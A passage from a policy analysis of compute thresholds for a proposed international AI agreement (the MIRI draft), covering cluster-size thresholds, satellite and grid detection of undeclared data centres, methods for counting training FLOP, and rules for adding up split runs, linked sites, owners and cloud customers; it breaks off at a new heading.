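With the rates that Sevilla and colleagues used in 2022, 0.281 for hardware and 0.541 for algorithms, L is 1.2 years. Epoch AI's updated estimates are that hardware improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold. These correspond to continuous rates of 0.30 and 1.10, which reduce L to 8.6 months. Given the uncertainty about both rates, L could be between 6.1 and 14.2 months.

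If the longest useful training run is 8.6 months, reaching 10^24 FLOP in that time takes 45 H100s, and the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 looks stricter than necessary. If only hardware progress is considered, the longest useful run is 3.6 years and nine H100s are enough, which is fewer than the threshold.

The same calculation shows that the executive order's two thresholds fitted together poorly. The order required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations, but a cluster with 9 per cent of its threshold speed for clusters could complete such a run in 8.6 months at 50 per cent utilisation. This mattered little in the US, where developers had to report large runs separately. With the same thresholds, a treaty that used cluster declarations to reveal hidden runs would have left a large gap.

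The formula probably gives too short a horizon for a treaty, though. It assumes that a developer can buy better chips next year and that rivals will overtake a slow project. A state with a secret cluster may be unable to replace its chips, because the agreement tracks sales. The MIRI draft would also restrict research on better algorithms and chips, so both growth rates should fall. If they fell to a quarter of Epoch's estimates, the longest useful run would last almost three years, and a threshold of 16 would have to drop to 11. If progress stopped, the formula would give no limit. Because a violator can wait longer when an agreement slows progress, Scher and colleagues' two years seems a better assumption than 8.6 months.

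### Which sites other states can find

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, examined how small a data centre must be to go unnoticed by outsiders. Cooling equipment is the main clue. A building for 10,000 H100-equivalents covers only about 2,000 square metres, but it needs large chillers or an array of cooling towers. Only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower, so such a data centre would stand out in a satellite image. Smaller sites use cooling equipment that is common on other buildings, and a hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container.

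| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres of at least this size worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The counts come from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim and include data centres of every kind. The figure for the largest sites is probably too low, because the study missed some Chinese and company-owned facilities. There is no separate estimate for 1,000 H100-equivalents, so Koopmanschap and Barten could only place that count between the other two.

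Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable and that detection becomes much harder below that. The evidence for this exact threshold is thin and comes mainly from a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be as low as about 3,000 H100-equivalents. They acknowledge that they relied on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues also think that intelligence services can probably find sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but this is their judgement rather than a measurement.

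These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide chips. A state could generate its own electricity or put the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of it. However, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that fewer than a thousand US sites could take even 2,000 chips while keeping the chips below a fifth of the site's load. Koopmanschap and Barten say that deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out. Researchers using open sources have located only a minority of the world's chips so far. Epoch AI's catalogue, which concentrates on the largest sites, accounts for 15 per cent of some 20 million advanced AI chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch's warning that the many obscure sites below 100 MW could add up to significant computing power.

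If the threshold were 10,000 H100-equivalents, other states would have a good chance of spotting an undeclared site, but a site just under that size could perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 8.6 months, more than 200 times the MIRI draft's limit for a run. A threshold based on what satellites can detect would therefore suit only an agreement that allowed runs of that size.

A lower threshold is still worth having because satellites are not the only way to check compliance. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret data centres. Like Harack and colleagues, they think that advances in distributed training may make it necessary to monitor even fairly small data centres, such as those with 5,000 chips. A sales record can reveal a purchase of 200 chips that would not be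 visible by satellite. If the threshold is 16 chips, the buyer's government then has to show where the chips are, but if it is 10,000, the record alone doesn't show that there was anything to declare.

### Declaring the largest sites first

States could not find all their small clusters at once, so Scher and colleagues suggest starting with the largest. In one version, states would declare every site above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and so on down. An appendix to the draft has a different schedule, shown here with the time that a cluster of each size would need to reach the two run thresholds:

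| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Large clusters are the most urgent to declare because they can complete a prohibited run quickly. They are also the easiest to find, and they hold most of the chips. Scher and colleagues fitted a statistical distribution to data on AI supercomputers and found that a state could register most of its chips early, even if it registered most of its clusters later.

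For listed sizes of 10,000 H100-equivalents and below, the appendix's deadlines fall at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a prohibited run. But each deadline covers a range of sizes, so a cluster of 900 H100-equivalents would have until day 100, although it could reach 10^24 FLOP in 13 days. The appendix partly makes up for this by requiring owners to report every covered cluster to their own government on day 1. If governments had to pass on those reports immediately, before checking them, other states would at least know what to look for.

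Staging also gives people time to hide chips, as Scher and colleagues admit. The owner of a site with 12,000 H100-equivalents could spread them over 13 buildings and gain 99 days. The draft forbids splitting up chips to escape the rules, but inspectors would first have to discover the move. A simpler rule would base each owner's deadline on the chips it held on the day the parties signed, so that nobody could gain time by moving chips afterwards.

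The schedule also conflicts with the treaty text. Article V requires a complete register within 120 days, while the appendix allows two years to find clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. A state that followed the appendix would be in breach of Article V for about 20 months. Worse, other states could not tell whether a cluster missing from the register had not been found yet or was part of a secret project. The parties could avoid this by requiring the first register to include every cluster of 100 H100-equivalents or more, and setting a later deadline for smaller ones.

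### Whether sixteen is too low

Critics of the draft argue that 16 H100s are harmless. When the draft appeared, the largest training runs used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and had not caused a catastrophe. 16 H100s would take about 1,000 years to perform that much computation. Even if algorithms became ten times more efficient, 64 H100s would take 25 years to match those runs. In the critics' view, the draft would burden thousands of universities and small companies without improving safety.

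The arithmetic is right, but Scher and colleagues want to keep violators below 10^24 FLOP, not just away from the largest runs of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best models of its time, took only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They argue that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need, and that the amount keeps falling as algorithms improve, so the limit should leave a wide margin. With 64 H100s, a violator would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months instead of two years.

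They also think the threshold would affect few people by accident. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and hardly any individuals own that many. They did not set it lower because small clusters are hard to find. They think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to locate and sites with 10,000 probably are too, but sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Still, they say the inspectorate might eventually have to reduce the threshold to eight.

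The cost argument is weaker than the safety argument. A price of $500,000 protects hobbyists, but a university department or a start-up could afford it. Under the memory limit, ten H200s are enough to require a declaration. If 10,000 to 30,000 data centres are already large enough for 100 H100-equivalents, even more places could hold 17. It is unknown how many of them contain AI chips, and the parties would need at least a rough count to judge whether an inspectorate could cope.

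Most of the disagreement is about the run threshold. If the parties prohibited runs above 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^24, the same two-year calculation would give a cluster threshold of 1,600 H100s. If the run threshold is 10^24 FLOP, a cluster threshold much above 16 H100s is hard to justify.

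## Deciding when a training run must be declared

A limit of 10^24 FLOP only works if the parties count operations in the same way. They can count from the model or from the chips, and the two methods can give quite different totals for the same run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, notes that no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute. Most estimates leave out test runs and post-training and cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns general abilities. Official standards may take a while, since the European Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models as of October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

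### Counting one run both ways

Developers train language models on tokens, which are fragments of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. For each token, the computer makes a forward pass, in which the model predicts what comes next, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model's parameters. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as much work, so the total is six operations per parameter per token:

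FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model has enough detail to try this out. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but each token passes through only 37 billion of them. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

In the second method, an inspector multiplies the number of chips by their speed, their utilisation and the running time. This requires no knowledge of the model.

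DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on Nvidia's H800, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100. The result depends heavily on the speed and utilisation that an inspector assumes:

| Method | Estimate for DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 6 × all parameters × tokens | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Chips at 16-bit speed, 40% utilisation | 3.8 × 10^24 |
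| Chips at 8-bit speed, 50% utilisation | 9.5 × 10^24 |

The second row is an easy mistake to make. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer the formula only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. The last row uses the assumptions behind the MIRI draft's cluster threshold. An inspector could reasonably make the same assumptions, because DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit format, and would then get almost three times the first figure. To match the first row, utilisation would have to be 35 per cent of the 16-bit speed or 17 per cent of the 8-bit speed.

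Even with perfect records, a meter on the chips could count more operations than the Commission's method does. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. If they repeat the whole forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The Commission excludes the repeated operations from its count.

The first method requires inspectors to have access to the developer's code and records, because parameter and token counts are commercial secrets. Inspectors without that access can use the second method and assume 100 per cent utilisation, which gives an upper limit. V3's chips could not have performed more than 1.9 × 10^25 operations in the reported time, even at 8 bits. That would be enough to show that the run stayed within a 10^26 threshold, but not a 10^25 one.

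A treaty could require the inputs to both formulas so that inspectors could check one result against the other. Suppose DeepSeek had declared the same chip-hours for a model that needed only 10^24 FLOP. That would imply that the chips averaged 11 per cent of their 16-bit speed, and inspectors could ask whether the chips had also been used for something else.

The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer could therefore honestly report 7.8 × 10^24 for a run that took 1.01 × 10^25, just over the EU's threshold. A treaty could close this gap by requiring a declaration whenever the top of the error range crosses the threshold.

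### What belongs in the total

**Number format.** The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its bit length. Scher and colleagues count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as one and a 32-bit operation as two, so a developer can't lower its total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit operations. If they counted only 16-bit equivalents, a run done entirely in 8 bits would count for half as much.

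**Synthetic data and reinforcement learning.** Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute used to write all 100. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token and training takes six, so for answers of equal length and models of equal size, writing accounts for 200 of every 260 operations. A rule that counted only training would miss 77 per cent of the compute.

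The MIRI draft lists reinforcement learning as training but doesn't specify whether the compute used to generate trial answers counts toward a run's total. It should specify this, since generating those answers can take most of the run's compute.

The Commission makes an exception for publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. In a treaty, this exception would be a loophole, because a state could use a large amount of compute to generate a dataset, publish it and leave that compute out of its declaration.

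The Commission also excludes failed experiments whose results the developer discards. That is reasonable for a rule about a finished model, but other states can't confirm that a developer deleted the result of a run it called a failure. The MIRI draft avoids the problem by requiring a report before the run starts, when nobody knows whether it will succeed. It also counts large searches for good training settings as training runs if they update a model's parameters.

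A report that arrives after training is too late to prevent anything, because a finished model is easy to copy. DeepSeek-V3's parameters, for example, take up roughly 700 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Developers can usually report in advance, because they have to reserve chips for a large run. The European Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before starting, and to keep tracking it if the estimate falls below the threshold. A treaty would also need to require a second report when the run ends, because runs often change along the way.

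### Three thresholds in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit training computation instead. They cite as a precedent the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They argue that a numerical cap prevents disputes over how to interpret vaguer language.

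A state must report any training run above 10^22 FLOP to the inspectorate before the run begins. The report must include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, must then approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the inspectorate can request saved copies of the unfinished model and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

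Scher and colleagues write that models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared harmless. They want to monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP partly to learn how much capability a given amount of computation produces. If models in that range improved unexpectedly, the inspectorate would know that training methods had advanced despite the draft's restrictions on research, and could lower the thresholds.

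They also expect hobbyists not to cross 10^22 FLOP by accident, but people can rent chips. A run of that size takes about 2,800 H100-hours, or $5,600 at $2 an hour. A graduate student could afford that but would need approval from two governments. One of the Commission's examples is a 600-million-parameter model, small enough to run on a phone, whose training took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The inspectorate can create exemptions for areas such as medicine and self-driving cars, and it would probably need to do so often.

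The second threshold bans post-training runs larger than 10^23 FLOP, including further training of models that predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Governments can't stop people from using those that are free to download, but they may be able to prevent large modifications to them.

The draft bans all training runs of 10^24 FLOP or more. This limit would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek-V3 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because they want a wide safety margin.

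An agreement could adopt these numbers without requiring such demanding reports. A state that refused to hand over its training data might still declare the site, the dates, the chips, the estimated FLOP and the model the run starts from. Inspectors could then check the size of the run, but not what the model was learning.

### Thresholds in domestic law

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a duty to declare runs. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities that pose "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the threshold. The notification gives the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and explains how the developer estimated it. The developer may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but its obligations continue while the Commission decides. A treaty should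 likewise require a state to declare a run before contesting the threshold, because a state that could contest it first might delay its declaration for months.

California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. But the law uses the total only to decide which developers and models it covers. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, but the report doesn't have to state the FLOP used. Larger developers must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A foreign government reading all these documents would still not know when or where a run took place.

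New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended in March 2026, will take effect in nearly the same form on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The text published by the New York State Senate covers anyone who has started to train such a model and "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, so a developer who stops at 90 per cent of a planned run still meets the definition.

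The table shows how large a dense model has to be to reach each threshold if its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens:

| Threshold (FLOP) | Parameters | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 110 million | MIRI draft: report and approval |
| 10^23 | 1.1 billion | MIRI draft: ban on post-training; EU guidelines: usual sign of a general-purpose model |
| 10^24 | 11 billion | MIRI draft: ban on all training |
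| 10^25 | 110 billion | EU AI Act: notification and risk management |
| 10^26 | 1.1 trillion | California and New York: transparency rules |

The domestic thresholds are higher partly because those laws let development continue and aim only at the leading companies. The laws also depend heavily on developers releasing their models. The EU's duties fall on companies that put a model on the European market, and California's main report is due at release. A state cheating on a treaty would have no reason to release its models.

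### Whether computation measures the danger

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* sets out the case for counting training compute. Nobody can build an advanced model without it, developers can estimate it beforehand, and others can verify it afterwards. Since the largest runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold exempts most universities and small companies. More compute reliably reduces a model's prediction errors, but the model's practical abilities improve less evenly. For example, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that gives no credit for nearly correct answers.

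Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, criticized these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between computation and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, because developers were also improving models through better data, post-training and extra computation at inference. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed within a year. By the six-operations formula, training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama, so the MIRI draft would have banned Falcon but allowed Llama.

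Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but only as a first filter. They wanted regulators to use the thresholds to pick out models for closer examination, not to decide which safety measures a model needed.

This defence works better for declarations than for bans, because a harmless run that crosses a declaration threshold only creates paperwork, while one that crosses a prohibition threshold deprives the world of a useful model. Hooker's comparison is therefore a stronger objection to the draft's prohibition threshold of 10^24 than to its declaration threshold of 10^22, which both Falcon and Llama exceeded.

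In January 2025 DeepSeek provided a harder case for both kinds of threshold. It had used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. It then fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced largely with R1, a technique called distillation. One of these, based on Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 72.6 per cent on a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 63.6 per cent for OpenAI's o1-mini.

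DeepSeek's paper doesn't give the computation for that fine-tuning, but the formula allows a rough estimate. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them twice, the training took

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (16 × 10^9) ≈ 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

That is less than a third of the MIRI draft's lowest threshold. Writing the examples would have added less than 10^21. A state could therefore have greatly improved an existing model without declaring anything.

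Distillation depends on a strong parent model, and both R1 and the original Qwen model took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. The draft would have banned both if it had been in force from the start. But it can't undo runs that developers finished before it took effect, and each year without an agreement adds more potential parent models. The Commission's guidelines don't close this gap, because they exclude the computation used to train the parent.

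The bill that New York's legislators first passed counted a model as frontier if it met the 10^26 test or was distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million, according to the National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). At $2 per H100-hour, the Qwen fine-tuning would have cost about $4,000, less than a thousandth of that threshold, so the distillation provision would not have covered it. The amended Act uses only the 10^26 test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A treaty would do better to require states to declare the parent of any model above a certain size that they train by distillation, whatever the computing cost.

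By 2026 the EU's threshold was also becoming a weaker sign that a model was exceptional. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months. The Commission had not committed to changing the number, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

Computation at inference is a different problem because it doesn't count toward a training run's total. A company can have a finished model attempt a problem 1,000 times and keep the best answer without adding to the model's training FLOP. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence much through inference alone, but warned that monitoring would become harder if capabilities kept growing. Fifteen months later, in *Verified Compute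 Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) treated AI research done by deployed models as a loophole that auditors would have to check for.

A run threshold is still worth having, because developers need large runs to create strong new base models and can't easily hide the chips that such runs require. It gives much less warning about improvements to existing models. If the parties are worried about those as well, they need to know how the chips are used between large runs.

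### Declaring every computing hour

Two proposals from the AI Futures Project in November 2026 would have AI companies account for all their computing, with no minimum run size. Lifland argues that even a rule about large runs requires this full accounting, because auditors can't enforce approval before training unless they know that nobody is training a model on chips they can't see. Lifland also warns that delaying runs while research continues would let better methods accumulate, which could lead to sudden progress once the runs began.

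The records that Dean and Larsen propose would show each job's chip-hours, when it ran, and which person or account was responsible. Inference records would also show which model was used and whether its output was later used for training. A run threshold misses this information in cases of distillation. In one example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing for research to improve capabilities and 19 per cent to serve customers, and later trains on a small part of the output it generated for customers.

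Both proposals are for companies, but states could adopt the same scope. Suppose a site with 10,000 H100s has to declare runs above 10^24 FLOP. In 30 days it has 7.2 million chip-hours available, and its one declared run used 5 million. The remaining 2.2 million could perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. The site might have used them for customers, hundreds of small experiments or a second large run. Under a run threshold the state need not say which, but it would have to if its declaration covered every chip-hour.

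If states must account for how they use all their computing, inspectors have to judge whether each project is labelled correctly as well as check the amounts. Dean and Larsen concede that capabilities research is hard to define precisely, and a state would have a strong incentive to describe a doubtful project as safety work or customer service. A full account would also reveal how much computing a state devotes to its military, unless the parties agreed on very broad categories.

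It would also be too imprecise to replace a low run threshold. At the site above, even the 6 per cent error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve would be 6 × 10^23 FLOP a month, sixty times the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval.

The parties could combine the two scopes by requiring each state to report total hours in a few broad categories for every declared cluster, and details of individual runs only above the run threshold. To hide a large run, a state would then have to falsify its hours as well as omit the run.

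## Adding up divided chips, runs and owners

Every threshold applies to a single unit, such as a cluster, a training run or a company, so an agreement has to define when several clusters, runs or companies count as one. Suppose a company uses 4 × 10^23 FLOP in each of three training runs. If the runs produce three unrelated models, each run stays well below the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. If the runs are three stages in training the same model, that model takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, but the company breaks the limit only if the agreement adds the stages together.

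The Chemical Weapons Convention adds up some chemicals by plant site, but chips in different places can work on the same job.

### Sites and networks

The simplest rule is to add up all the chips at one site, but drafters still have to define where a site ends. US air-pollution rules add up the emissions of "contiguous or adjacent" properties under one person's control. The Environmental Protection Agency once treated a Michigan gas plant and about 100 wells, spread over 43 square miles, as a single source because they worked together. In *Summit Petroleum v. EPA* (2012), a federal appeals court ruled that "adjacent" refers only to physical distance. If a treaty's inspectors read "site" the same way, they would count two distant data centres separately even if the centres operated together.

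*WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that WhiteFibre has linked two data centres 83 kilometres apart and sells them to customers as one cluster. If each data centre held 6,000 H100s and the cluster threshold was 10,000, a rule that counts each site separately would require no declaration, but a rule that counts linked sites together would, because they hold 12,000 in total.

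The US remote-access rule of November 2026 applies its threshold of 12,000,000 TPP to single data centres and to "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster, these are facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole. Three linked sites that each supply 5,000,000 TPP (about 316 H100s) to companies headquartered in China would together exceed the threshold.

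This definition depends on what the network does, while one of the MIRI draft's connection tests depends on how fast the network is. Inspectors can check speed more easily than function, but a speed threshold will need raising as ordinary connections improve. A definition based on function will last longer, but inspectors need to know how the operator runs the sites.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, found that sites that are each below the cluster threshold can together exceed the thresholds for training runs. This is the argument for memory limits and chip registries.

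### Common owners

If a registry records who owns each chip, the parties can also add up chips by owner. A company with 12 H100s in each of 50 branch offices would then count as owning 600. The MIRI draft has no ownership rule, so it would count those chips together only if the company networked them.

Drafters could borrow a test of common ownership from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Its 50 per cent affiliates rule extends the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any foreign company in which they own at least half, directly or indirectly. The rule adds their stakes together, so if two blacklisted companies own 30 and 25 per cent of a third company, the restrictions apply to it.

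BIS published the rule in September 2025 and suspended it that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the United States and China. A similar rule in a treaty would probably be contentious.

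A fixed percentage is easy to apply, but a company could own 49 per cent of ten others, direct their work, and still count as separate from all of them. California's SB 53 instead treats two companies as affiliates if one controls the other or the same person controls both. A developer of frontier models counts as large if it and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue therefore counts as large if its parent has $600 million. However, the law adds up only the affiliates' revenue, not their computing.

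For a treaty, who controls what the chips run matters more than who owns them. A developer that owns 4,000 H100s and leases another 8,000 for its exclusive use can train on 12,000. A rule based on ownership would count 8,000 of those as the lessor's.

State-owned companies are a problem for either test. The Chinese state controls China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, so a literal reading would treat three competitors as one owner, while three private American competitors would remain separate. The European Commission faced a similar question in 2016 when reviewing a nuclear power venture between France's EDF and China General Nuclear. It concluded that China General Nuclear was not independent of the state body that supervised it, and added up the turnover of China's state-owned energy companies. A treaty could avoid the problem by tracing ownership only up to the highest company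 that directs the computing, unless a government ministry directs it itself.

Counting the chips of related companies together can weaken a limit that is set as a percentage. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has since rescinded, let certain approved companies place at most 25 per cent of their computing power outside a list of favoured countries. According to the text on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces US regulations, a company's total included chips "owned by the entity and all its subsidiary and parent entities". A company with 80,000 equally fast chips could have placed 20,000 of them outside those countries. If it had bought a subsidiary with another 40,000 of the same chips, its allowance would have risen to 30,000.

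### Customers of several clouds

Adding up chips by owner would miss a developer that rents all its chips, so the parties would also have to add up what each customer uses. If a customer performs 4 × 10^25 operations at each of three cloud companies, none of the companies sees a run above 10^26, but their records add up to 1.2 × 10^26.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that cloud companies should be responsible for recognising when one entity acts as several customers, and suggested that they share information to identify buyers who spread their purchases among companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, explains why sharing matters. A single provider can fairly easily recognise a run divided among its own data centres, but combining several providers' records is much harder.

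Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that authorities can detect such splitting, which they compare to dividing bank transactions. In their scheme, a provider first checks three features of each job against thresholds: its total operations, its speed, and the rate at which its machines exchange data. A job that reaches all three thresholds counts as training, and one that reaches only one or two counts as potential training. They deliberately set the threshold for total operations low, so that to enforce a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, they would flag individual jobs from 10^24.

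The second step adds up each customer's flagged jobs. It combines consecutive jobs, as well as simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data. If the combined operations or speed reach a limit, the customer is due for inspection. Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job doesn't help, because a customer can add fake activity but can't remove the computation that training needs.

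They make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest training runs.
- These companies can record the necessary measurements without reading customers' code or data.
- They know who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to one another or to a central body.
- Developers want to finish a run within about 18 months.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the reporting is only partly in place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also calls detection without shared information "challenging". To protect privacy, providers could report a customer identifier instead of a name, but the records would match only if every provider used the same identifier for the same company. The scheme would also fail to link two subsidiaries of the same parent if they had different identifiers, unless the agreement included an ownership rule.

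Seferis and Fist think the main obstacle is political, because American, European and Chinese authorities would have to agree on a common procedure. A treaty could establish that procedure and an inspectorate to receive the reports. Each state would then have to let an international body see who rents large amounts of compute on its territory.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) objects that if customers can make training look like other work, providers won't know which jobs to add up, and the defence against splitting fails. Seferis and Fist would flag anything large enough, whatever it appears to be. That makes disguising training less useful but produces many false alarms. At their rated speed, 390 H100s perform 10^24 operations in 30 days, so a company that runs a moderately popular chatbot could have its jobs flagged every month. Seferis and Fist accept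 false alarms because few companies can afford the largest runs, but many more can afford 390 chips.

Their scheme also works much better for high run thresholds than for low ones. The MIRI draft sets its reporting threshold at 10^22 FLOP. If providers flagged jobs at a hundredth of that, they would have to report every job above 10^20 FLOP. Such a job takes about 28 H100-hours and costs about $56 at $2 an hour. Thousands of data centres could host it, so the assumption of fewer than ten providers would also fail.

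The time assumption is also weaker under a treaty that slows AI development, since a violator can then wait longer without falling behind. Seferis and Fist count their method as effective if it makes a secret run take three years or more, because they expect the rest of the field to have advanced by then. They also say the method would fail if training could be split into parts that exchange almost no data.

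### Stages of one model

Adding up computing by model avoids the question of who the customer is. SB 53 includes in a model's total the computing used for any later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, above the law's threshold of 10^26. The wording is less clear on whether a second company that does the reinforcement learning must include the first company's computing.

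The European Commission's guidelines count later training toward a developer's total if the developer does it or commissions it. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes responsible for the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

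The one-third test spares small companies, but it leaves a gap that would matter in a treaty. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. But the first company stayed below that threshold, and the second added only 22 per cent of the first company's compute, so neither has to notify anyone under the Commission's criterion.

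The MIRI draft has a similar gap even when there is only one developer. It bans any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP, but doesn't say that successive runs on the same model count together. Two runs of 6 × 10^22 FLOP could each be legal although the model received 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP in total. The draft's definition of a training run covers any process that optimises a model's parameters, so inspectors could argue that the two runs were one. An explicit rule that successive runs count together would be safer.

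A treaty could attach a running total to each model and require whoever trains it further to add to that total. Without a minimum, this would burden many people. Anyone who fine-tuned a public model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would start from that total and have to make a declaration, even for an afternoon's work on one chip. The parties could instead require a new declaration only when the compute added since the last one exceeds, for example, 10^21 FLOP. Small additions would still trigger a declaration once their sum exceeded that minimum.

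### Periods of time

Rules for adding up chip purchases need a time limit, because nearly every company would eventually cross a threshold that counted all its past purchases. One licence exception in the AI Diffusion Rule capped each buyer's TPP per calendar year, and buyers had to notify BIS when they reached the cap, according to JD Supra's summary. The cap was 26,900,000 TPP, or about 1,700 H100s. A buyer could therefore have received 1,700 on 31 December and 1,700 more on 1 January. A rolling 12-month period would have counted all 3,400 together.

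For training, Seferis and Fist's method checks every interval between a customer's first and last job, so a customer gains nothing by waiting for a new year. Their limit on combined speed also identifies customers who are on course for a large total before they reach it. If the parties keep a running total for each model, they need no time limit, because a model keeps what it has learned however long its developer pauses training.

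### Adding up too much

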